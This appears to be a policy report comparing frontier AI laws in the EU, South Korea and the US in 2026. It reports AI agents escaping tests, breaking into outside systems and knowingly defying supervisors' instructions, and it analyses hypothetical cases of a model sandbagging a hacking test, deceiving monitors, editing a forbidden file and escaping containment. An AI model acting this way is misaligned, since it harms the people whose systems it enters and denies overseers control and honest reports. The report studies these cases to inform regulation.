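In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening a case. It must have provisionally found that the company broke the AI Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious harm. This power could apply even to a careful company with a dangerous model, because the danger could itself be evidence that the company failed to reduce a systemic risk.

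The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers over companies that release new models every few months. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Pisonero Hernández, a journalist at Agence Europe, put the whole office at 140 people, of whom 40 worked on AI safety.

### The first months of enforcement

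On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

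The Commission's public tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

In October the European Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said developers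 of the most advanced models were asked, among other things, whether those models ran in environments they could not break out of.

These are early steps, and a request for documents will not stop an agent from escaping. But a company can face enforcement action merely for failing to answer a request properly, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). California's attorney general, by contrast, had to open an investigation and serve a subpoena to get similar information from OpenAI.

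#### Reporting what went wrong

The duty to report incidents has worked unevenly. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. A Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report of this incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI did file a report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked, which The Next Web calls the first serious incident report since the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

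It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law over the RubyGems incident. Euractiv notes that the AI Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. An agent that gets into a software repository without damaging anything may have caused none of these. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

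California's law has a similar gap. The Code's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches narrows the gap slightly in Europe, but it binds only signatories and covers only serious breaches.

#### Models still in testing

Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers accidents during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. But the Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

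The two positions are easier to reconcile for a model that the company eventually releases, because the company's duties then cover the model's whole lifecycle, including its development. A model that is never released might never come under the Act. The Hugging Face agents ran on two models, one of them unreleased, so OpenAI's duties could differ between the two models even though both were part of the same incident.

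The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a company can legally place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. Purely internal tools are normally exempt, but systemic-risk models are not. Even so, the Act may not cover many of the powerful models that companies use only in-house, because it defines putting a system into service by reference to use in the EU, and the largest developers do most of their research in California.

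The remedies are also poorly suited to models that nobody is selling, because withdrawing them from sale achieves little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the unsafe model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators might restrict models' internet access until the company had fixed the safety problem. In the summer of 2026, that would have been more useful than a recall.

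The EU could remove most of the doubt by applying the safety duties as soon as a training run passes the threshold, whether or not the company plans a release. California's law already treats anyone who has started training a frontier model as a developer.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law, amended the AI Act to make it simpler to apply. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Ambassadors of the national governments confirmed the agreed text on 13 May, as recorded in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

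The main effect of the Omnibus was to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices, most of which were due to apply in August 2026. They now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that already has its own safety rules. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule.

The AI Act's rules for powerful models, which the Commission left out of its 2021 proposal, came into force before most of the rules that the proposal contained. The Act's rules on hiring tools will not apply for another year, but the developer of a powerful model used in such a tool must already assess whether the model could help with a biological weapon.

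The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, such as a chatbot built by the company that trained its model. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, national authorities still enforce the rules for most other systems. Putting the model and the chatbot under one regulator makes sense because the people who understand the model can also oversee how it is used, though this adds to the workload of a small office.

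### Pressure from the European Parliament

Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, wants the Commission to act faster. After the Hugging Face break-in, he complained that the EU had learned about it from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Herbosch reports that OpenAI did inform the AI Office, so Benifei may have been objecting partly to the timing. More broadly, he argued that the office should look for problems without waiting for companies to announce them.

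In September he told Soares that the office already had the legal powers it needed but lacked political backing, resources and technical expertise. The Parliament has some influence here because it shares control of the EU budget. But only the Commission can introduce almost all EU bills, so members of the Parliament who want a stronger law have to persuade the Commission to propose one.

Benifei has asked for rules on liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed him about the gap left when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win in court. The EU has a new Product Liability Directive that covers software, but the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that a manufacturer may be able to argue that it lost control of its product against its will. A company whose AI agent had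 escaped could use this defence. The directive also compensates only individuals, so a hacked company such as Hugging Face could not claim under it.

The full Parliament has been less specific. On 12 November it voted 405 to 133 for a resolution on AI in EU institutions that included a call for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The resolution, which does not bind the Commission, mostly concerned other subjects, such as keeping people responsible for political decisions.

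The Commission has maintained that it needs no new law. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place". Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, nonetheless promised to bring the leading developers together to discuss the pace of AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, and Brussels was considering a global agreement.

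The Commission is right that it should use its existing powers before asking for more. But enforcement cannot be relied on to settle how the Act applies to unreleased models, because a court might reject the Commission's reading after a long case. A short amendment would be safer, and the Omnibus showed that the EU can change the Act fairly quickly when governments want it to.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

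South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, after combining 19 bills. Much of the law promotes the AI industry. The rest mainly requires labels for AI-generated content and sets extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical devices, hiring and loans.

South Korea's law covers the most powerful systems in a single article, Article 32. A company whose system used more than a certain amount of computation in training must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative to handle these duties, which matters because most frontier developers are foreign. The article does not mention loss of control or weapons.

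The Assembly left the computation threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 operations. The decree also required that the system use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect on 22 January 2026, the ministry said that no model in the world yet met all the conditions.

In May, Epoch AI counted only three models that would qualify under South Korea's rules even if computation were the only criterion, compared with about eighteen under the EU's threshold. A government can reasonably start with the largest systems, but if its rules cover none, it gets no practice in supervising them.

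The penalties are also weak. If a company neglects Article 32, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is too small to make any frontier developer change a release date. The order itself might still influence a company that wanted to sell to Korean businesses or the government.

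The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would impose no fines and investigate only serious cases, such as deaths or grave violations of rights. It offered companies guidance and a help desk instead. Korean start-ups had complained mainly about the labelling rules and the vague category of high-impact AI, and few of them would ever train a model using close to 10^26 operations. The grace period was therefore mostly a response to other parts of the law, but it also applies to frontier developers, until at least January 2027.

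### What each legislature left to later rules

The EU's legislators wrote the training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations into the AI Act. The Commission can change it, but the Parliament or the national governments can veto the change. South Korea's legislators let the government set the threshold.

South Korean officials set the threshold by decree, so they can look at the latest models before they choose. That ought to produce a better threshold, but they chose conditions that no model met. A government can use the decree to limit a law's effect, and a safety duty that legislators voted for may then apply to nobody.

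The EU took a similar chance with the content of the duties, which depends heavily on a Code that legislators never voted on. In March 2025, several of the Parliament's negotiators wrote to the Commission to protest that a draft made it optional for companies to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they said was not what they had agreed. The drafters kept loss of control and CBRN weapons on the compulsory list, so the Code suited people worried about catastrophic risk fairly well, but future drafters could take those risks off the list.

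Delegation has a clear advantage for both the European Union and South Korea, because officials can update the rules without asking legislators to reopen the law. If Korean officials decide after the summer's break-ins that their conditions are too narrow, they can lower the threshold by decree and bring existing models under Article 32.

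## What draws legislators' attention to AI risk, and what the attention changes

Members of Congress talked much more about catastrophic AI risk in autumn 2026 than at the start of the year, probably in large part because AI agents had recently broken into outside computer systems and people inside AI companies had given public warnings. By early December, this attention had not led Congress to pass a frontier safety law, whereas California passed one in 2025 without comparable alarm.

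### Two theories of political attention

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three processes that run largely independently of one another. Events and statistics draw attention to a problem. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone in power asks for them. Politics changes, such as through an election or a shift in the public mood. A new law becomes likely when a problem, a proposal and favourable politics coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) retells his example of health maintenance organisations, a type of American health insurer. Health spending was a familiar problem in the early 1970s, and the head of a policy group already had the idea of private, competing insurers when the window opened.

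Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), tried to explain why policy on many subjects barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. In their account, a small circle of officials and specialists normally controls policy on a subject with little interference. When the subject's public image changes, or opponents take it to another institution, a burst of attention brings in people who want a different policy. Nuclear power was one of their main examples.

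Kingdon's theory predicts that an AI incident will lead to a law only if somebody has a bill ready and the politics allows it. In September 2026 Congress had plenty of bills but struggled to reach consensus because Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Baumgartner and Jones's theory predicts a long period of little policy change, then a sudden large change. It also predicts that campaigners who fail in one institution will try another, as supporters of frontier safety rules did when they won laws in the states while Congress stalled.

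Both theories are easy to fit to these events. When a bill fails, for example, a follower of Kingdon can always say that the politics wasn't ready. The size of policy changes is a better test. Baumgartner and Jones expect policy to change rarely but sometimes by a lot, but the state laws of 2025 and 2026 mostly require what careful companies already did. Their theory will look better if Congress passes a strict law in 2027.

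### How much attention AI risk gets

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 18 witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The jump in 2023 followed ChatGPT's release and looks like one of Baumgartner and Jones's bursts. Interest has grown in legislatures elsewhere too. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024.

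These figures cover AI of every kind. The hearing data has categories for health, energy and national security, among others, but none for catastrophic risk. There seems to be no published count of how often "AGI", "superintelligence" or "extinction" appears in the Congressional Record or in Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament.

In January 2026 Zephaniah Roe, a volunteer, had Claude search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress and had GPT-4o score them. In *What Washington Says About AGI*, Roe reports that Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members and that about 20 took AGI seriously. About a third of those 20 worried only or mainly about losing a race with China, not necessarily about losing control of AI.

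In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Claude graded the members first, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators' grades but fewer of the House members'. This count used different questions and scoring from the earlier one, so comparing them doesn't show that concern grew eightfold. Concern probably did grow, since many members spoke about the subject for the first time that autumn.

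Even 42 senators are well short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and expressing concern does not commit a senator to a particular bill. A commenter on Roe's post who works in policy warned that politicians can say they are concerned about a problem and then vote against every bill on it.

Party differences were already clear before the September warnings. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorted 256 members by their statements and bills. Nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical. Many of these positions were loosely held, at least among Democrats. When the reporter asked members to check their labels, anxious press officers called, and the critical group ended up with a dozen fewer Democrats.

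### Incidents and warnings

The July break-in at Hugging Face and the September warnings seem to have had different effects. Two House bills appeared the same week as news of the break-in, but both drew on earlier drafts. The incident mainly gave sponsors a better argument for the bills, much as Kingdon would expect.

Lawmakers made a rush of statements about AI after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit the industry with a public warning on 8 September. Within three days, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported growing calls for new rules. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted one House Democrat as saying, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency".

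Coxon's resignation was not the only event that could have increased legislators' attention. Congress had been away for much of August, and in the week after the resignation, members returned to Washington, research groups revealed more hijacked websites, and the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. It is therefore unclear whether a frightened insider moves legislators more than an actual break-in does. There appears to be no causal study that separates these influences, or that measures the effect of an AI incident on a bill's progress.

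The incidents did influence what legislators proposed. Hawley's liability bill, for instance, is about hacking by AI agents.

Expert testimony has alarmed members of Congress before without producing a law. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that at the House hearing on China in June 2025, Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected the witnesses had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". The following spring, Newsday reported that House members at a meeting were worried about what Anthropic had disclosed about its Mythos model. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat who attended, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits.

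Solender observes that Congress now tends to cooperate across party lines during crises. His examples are the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the COVID pandemic and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. These examples give supporters of AI legislation only limited reason for optimism, because the pandemic had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans and the Hugging Face break-in killed nobody.

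### An experiment on state legislators

The best causal evidence on how legislators respond to messages about AI comes from a field experiment in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). Working with an AI think tank, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails described the think tank. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about the economy, regardless of the legislator's party (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, LSE, 2024).

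The Hugging Face incident was a vivid story with technical evidence behind it, so the result helps explain legislators' interest in it. But the experiment measured engagement rather than votes, and a 34% increase may be small in absolute terms if few offices responded to the control email. The emails did not compare warnings of extinction with warnings of ordinary harm, so the study can't show which would work better.

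Surveys offer even less evidence of what members of Congress privately believe about catastrophic risk, so any account of those beliefs is mostly guesswork. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI, and it covered 690 local officials' views on uses such as self-driving cars and robotic surgery.

### Advocates, staff and money

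Campaigners help to organise attention, but it is hard to measure how much of it they create. ControlAI's list of more than 125 British supporters, for instance, includes an unknown number who already agreed with the group.

Outside experts have more influence when legislators have few of their own. Noveck (2025) told a House committee in written testimony that congressional committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980, and that expertise at Congress's research agencies has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Philanthropists have filled some of the gap. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic AI risk, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. These fellows could affect which experts an office invites and how it drafts a bill. Nobody seems to have compared offices with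 fellows to similar offices without them, and offices already interested in AI are more likely to want a fellow.

Advocacy groups also depend on a small number of donors, who do not fund every campaign about AI catastrophe. The Center for AI Policy existed to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. Its director, Green-Lowe, wrote that its usual funders had turned it down and that it would close within 30 days without new money.

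AI companies can spend far more, and they do not all want the same policies. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign network with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that AI interests were spending a "tremendous amount of money" on the 2026 elections and that this affected members of Congress. The spending could have a large effect even if it changes no votes, because a member who fears a well-funded opponent may avoid the subject.

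Public opinion does not explain the timing well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute, in which 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Congress had that support for three years before the rush of September 2026. Agreeing with a pollster also takes little effort. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), which is not specifically about AI, found that state legislators respond most to politically engaged partisans among their constituents. If the same is true of AI, a few people who call their representatives about it may matter more than a large majority who rarely think about it.

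### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some researchers, such as Timnit Gebru, say that warnings of extinction divert attention from harm that AI already does, including misinformation, bias and loss of privacy. As *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument, the warnings do this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies turn discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write bills about AI that does not exist yet.

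Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the warnings have most of these effects. They think ChatGPT's success, for example, is a simpler explanation for the growth in investment. They also reject the assumption that more attention to one kind of risk must mean less for another, pointing out that in 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes. Uuk, one of the co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, so evidence from other sources would be useful.

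Legislatures' actions also suggest little crowding out. American states passed 150 AI laws in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, but only California and New York passed frontier safety laws that year. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by state legislatures' AI committees with research on how people interact with computers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the relevant papers, but the reports gave significantly less emphasis to severe, unlikely scenarios.

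Congress has sometimes put other issues ahead of catastrophic risk. The House voted 409–2 for the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Ted Cruz cancelled a mark-up before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

The critics would have a stronger case if they focused on political bargains, which could weaken protections against present harms even if nobody is distracted from them. The Great American AI Act, for example, would have exchanged federal frontier rules for limits on many state laws, including California's law on training data. Legislators who care mostly about catastrophe might accept such a trade, and people affected by present harms would then lose some protection.

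The danger's likelihood also affects how much attention it deserves. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading arguments do not establish that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. He reasons that money, like power, is useful for many goals, but most people who want money would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it. As evidence that models also understand such limits, he cites GPT-4o's refusal to infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research.

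The Hugging Face incident weakens that evidence, because OpenAI's agents told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions and carried on. Thorstad could fairly reply that breaking into a website is very far from taking over the world. But legislators can reasonably require companies to report escaped agents even if part of the argument for human extinction is wrong.

### Do the warnings serve large companies?

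Other sceptics think the companies encourage the fear for profit. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Republicans in Congress were dismissing the September warnings as a money grab. There is some logic to this view, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power, and costly rules can keep smaller competitors out of the market. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. They may do so because they expect the rules to hurt their rivals more.

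Industry's share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Over the same period, government's share fell from 35% to 10% and academia's from 26% to 15%.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined the possible effects of this influence by coding statements from about 15 hours of testimony at six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses presented AI as enormously beneficial, impossible to stop and tied to American values. Leach found that senators often repeated these ideas without the witnesses' qualifications. For example, Sam Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer but could not yet, while Senator Blumenthal spoke of curing cancer as one of its productive uses. Blumenthal also told a hearing that he did not expect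 a pause in AI development.

Leach's findings support a narrower criticism than the one about fear. In her account, companies benefited because senators came to see AI as inevitable, which made strict limits seem unrealistic. But her method cannot show that the testimony changed anyone's mind. Her table also lists Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as partly representing industry, although both asked for strict rules. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so the subcommittee did spend time on present harms.

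The three state laws do little to protect large AI companies from start-ups, because their main duties apply only to large companies. Altman's 2023 proposal to license any sufficiently capable model would have been a greater obstacle for start-ups. OpenAI later opposed both of California's main frontier safety bills, which is hard to explain if it wanted regulation to keep competitors out.

OpenAI changed its position again in 2026. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, the company contacted congressional offices and urged them to act. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it would lobby for mandatory national safety requirements and also support state laws. This could be sincere, an attempt to influence rules that now looked likely, or both, since a company can profit from a true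 warning. Legislators do not need to know the motive to check whether a bill exempts small firms, what state law it displaces, and whether someone independent of the companies judges their safety.

### Counting the days

The two American alarms of 2026 show how quickly attention led to different kinds of action. OpenAI's test failure became widely known in the week of 23 July, and the first two bills appeared that same week. Coxon resigned on 8 September.

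| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after 23 July | Days after 8 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | 0 | – |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar introduce their superintelligence ban | 62 | 15 |
| 29 September | Cruz blocks Warner's request to pass a safety bill | 68 | 21 |
| 2 December | Sponsors release draft text of the SAFE AI Act | 132 | 85 |
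| 5 December | Congress has still enacted no frontier safety law | 135 | 88 |

Legislators moved quickly when one or two members could act without anyone's permission. Other proposals came just as fast. On 24 September, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Progress stopped when a bill needed broad agreement, even though the Senate was able to pass bills that week. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that the Senate passed two of Mark Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency.

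California took much longer, and no comparable incident prompted it to act. About 600 days passed between the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 and the signing of SB 53 in September 2025, with a veto and an expert report in between. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had hardly changed between the two bills, but the proposal had become one the governor would accept.

Comparing those 600 days with Congress's 135 does not fairly show which legislature is faster. SB 1047 had passed the California Senate within 135 days of its introduction. But Congress had been working on AI before July. On 5 December, S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, was 432 days old, and almost 1,300 days had passed since the first Senate hearing with Altman. California also had an easier task, because Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship, and a bill's supporters did not need 60% of the Senate.

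The Congress that meets in January will have several detailed bills and a good idea of the objections to each, as Wiener did after the veto. Another incident would probably bring a new set of bills within days. The incident would lead to a law only if it also changed the minds of some Republican senators and Trump, or of enough members to override his veto.

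## How the measures compare

As of December 2026, most frontier AI laws in force require developers to describe their precautions and report certain accidents. Compulsory government testing, shutdown orders and bans are still mostly proposals. The main exception is the European Union, whose officials can test a model themselves and have it taken off the market.

| Law or bill | What triggers it | Main duty | Who enforces it | Strongest sanction | Status, December 2026 |
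|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500m revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | Attorney general | $1m per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $3m for a repeat violation | Enacted; starts January 2027 |
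| SB 315, Illinois | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Attorney general | $3m for a repeat violation | Enacted; starts 2027 and 2028 |
| AI Act, EU | 10^25 operations, or designation by officials | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m; recall of the model | In force |
| AI Basic Act, South Korea | 10^26 operations and two further conditions | Assess and reduce risks | Science ministry | About $20,000 | In force; no fines until at least January 2027 |
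| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | 10^26 operations | Take part in federal testing | Energy Department runs the tests | Release ban; at least $1m a day | Pending |
| S. 3741 (DNA screening) | Selling synthetic DNA, or machines to make it, to US buyers | Screen orders and customers | Commerce Department | $750,000 | Pending |
| H.R. 9925 (FRONTIER Act) | 10^26 operations; more duties with higher revenue and spending | Framework, incident reports, outside verification | Commerce Department; attorneys general | Emergency order; $10m a day and prison for defying it | Pending |
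| H.R. 9917 (AI Kill Switch Act) | $100m of computing power and $500m revenue | Keep the means to shut a model down | Department of Homeland Security | Shutdown order; $20m a day for defying it | Pending |
| S. 5493 (Sanders–Casar ban) | Superintelligence or a precursor trait; 10^25 operations for the pause | Do not build it | New federal AI department | 20 years in prison | Pending |
| Artificial Superintelligence Bill, UK (terms from ControlAI's draft) | Power to overcome the state, or a precursor skill | Do not build it | Home Secretary; courts | Life imprisonment | Introduced without government support |

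Some of these fines apply once and others every day. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue sends a required incident report 30 days late. In California it could owe $1 million, if a court treated the delay as one violation. It could owe $30 million under the FRONTIER Act, $60 million under the Kill Switch Act and $300 million in the EU.

The figures in the American bills may shrink. New York's legislators cut the RAISE Act's top fine from $30 million to $3 million in a deal with the governor, and the bills in Congress have not yet passed a committee.

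### Loss of control and superintelligence

| Text | Loss of control | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No definition; reportable only if it causes death or injury | – |
| EU Code of Practice | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | – |
| S. 2938 | Any of seven kinds of behaviour, including acting contrary to instructions | Works alone for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most tasks, and might modify itself in ways that escape control |
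| FRONTIER Act | No definition and no requirement of harm | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pursuit, outside structured testing, of a goal the developer or operator did not intend | – |
| Sanders–Casar ban | – | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| ControlAI's draft | – | Can seriously damage UK security by overpowering or evading the authorities |

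These definitions lead to different conclusions about ordinary systems. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent not to edit a configuration file, and the agent edits it anyway because that is the quickest way to make the program run. Under S. 2938, this is a loss-of-control scenario if the programmer counts as an "operator", a term the bill does not define.

By contrast, the edit probably would not count under the Kill Switch Act, because the Act's definition depends on the system's goal, and the agent was pursuing the goal the programmer had set, a working program, by a forbidden method. The bill gives disobedience as an example only in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context, so the same edit to a power station's software might count. Under the EU's Code, nobody has lost control, because the programmer can undo the edit and close the agent.

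A model might deliberately do badly on a test of its hacking ability so that its developer will think it safe to release. S. 2938 covers this directly, since its definition of scheming includes hiding true capabilities. The Kill Switch Act would treat concealment from a monitor as a covered incident, but not if it occurs during structured testing.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are harder to apply. Both require a report when a model deceives its developer to subvert "controls or monitoring" in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. They exempt only evaluations designed to elicit deception. A hacking test is not designed to do that, so the exemption may not apply, but it is doubtful whether a test counts as controls or monitoring. The clause might also not cover a model that fooled an outside laboratory, because the model would not have deceived its developer directly.

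Legislators had a sensible reason to exempt some tests, since developers might test less thoroughly if they had to report every bad result as an accident. But evidence that a model hides its abilities is an unusually clear warning, and may be the only one before release. Legislators could require developers to include such results in the regular risk summaries that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already provide for, without calling them incidents.

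The third example is a system that designs proteins better than any biochemist and can do nothing else. It is not a superintelligence under S. 2938 or the main Sanders–Casar definition, because it outperforms people in only one field. It could not overpower the police or the army, so it would not meet ControlAI's definition either. The Sanders–Casar bill might still ban it if it could help someone design a biological weapon, because that ability is one of the bill's precursor traits. ControlAI's draft would treat it as having a precursor skill only if it could develop dangerous technology with little human direction.

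A specialised AI system, such as a protein model, could be dangerous without being superintelligent, and the main frontier laws would not cover it. SB 53, the EU's rules on powerful models and the FRONTIER Act apply only to general-purpose models, so they exclude specialised ones regardless of how much computation they use. S. 2938 and the Kill Switch Act cover any AI system above their thresholds, but a protein model might never reach them. The DNA screening bill would help because suppliers would check orders regardless of which system designed the sequence.

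### A model escapes from a test

Suppose a large American developer is testing a model that it plans to release in a few months. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train. During the test, the model gets onto the internet, breaks into another company's computers and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the repairs cost $50,000. On a Monday morning, the developer learns what happened.

Of the five measures most relevant to this case, only the FRONTIER Act would fairly clearly require the developer to tell a government. The developer would have to report within 72 hours, by Thursday morning. The report would have to give the date of the incident, explain why it was critical, and state whether it was connected with internal use of the model. Each day's delay could cost the developer $1 million. The hacked company could also file a report, because the bill lets the public do so, but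 officials would only have to review reports from developers.

The main doubt is whether this was a loss of control. The U.S. House text of the bill mentions "loss of control over a deployed model" in its section on state laws, but its list of reportable incidents leaves out "deployed", which suggests the sponsors wanted reports about unreleased models too. A company could reply that the bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce" and that a model under test is neither, though that would be harder to defend after the model had broken into another business.

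If the developer were large enough to need a private verifier, the Under Secretary of Commerce could order an extra assessment. A verifier that decided its earlier approval no longer held would have seven days to report this, and the developer would then have another seven to tell the verifier how it would respond. The Commerce Secretary could stop work on the model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and one cheap break-in might not be enough evidence of that.

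Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one of the bill's sponsors, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, was seeking new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in, and a mark-up in September. The July text requires large developers to explain how they protect model weights, but it sets no standard of its own for the environments in which they test models. The bill was still in committee in early December. It may also need approval from the Science Committee, since LegiScan shows that the House referred it there as well.

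The EU's AI Act probably covers the model, because the developer plans to release it and the Commission thinks the duties begin with the main training run. It is less clear that the developer must report the escape, because repairs costing $50,000 may not amount to serious harm to property. A company that had signed the Code would have until Saturday to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it could argue that this one was not serious. Either way, the developer would have to take the escape into account when assessing and reducing the model's risks, and the AI Office could demand documents about it.

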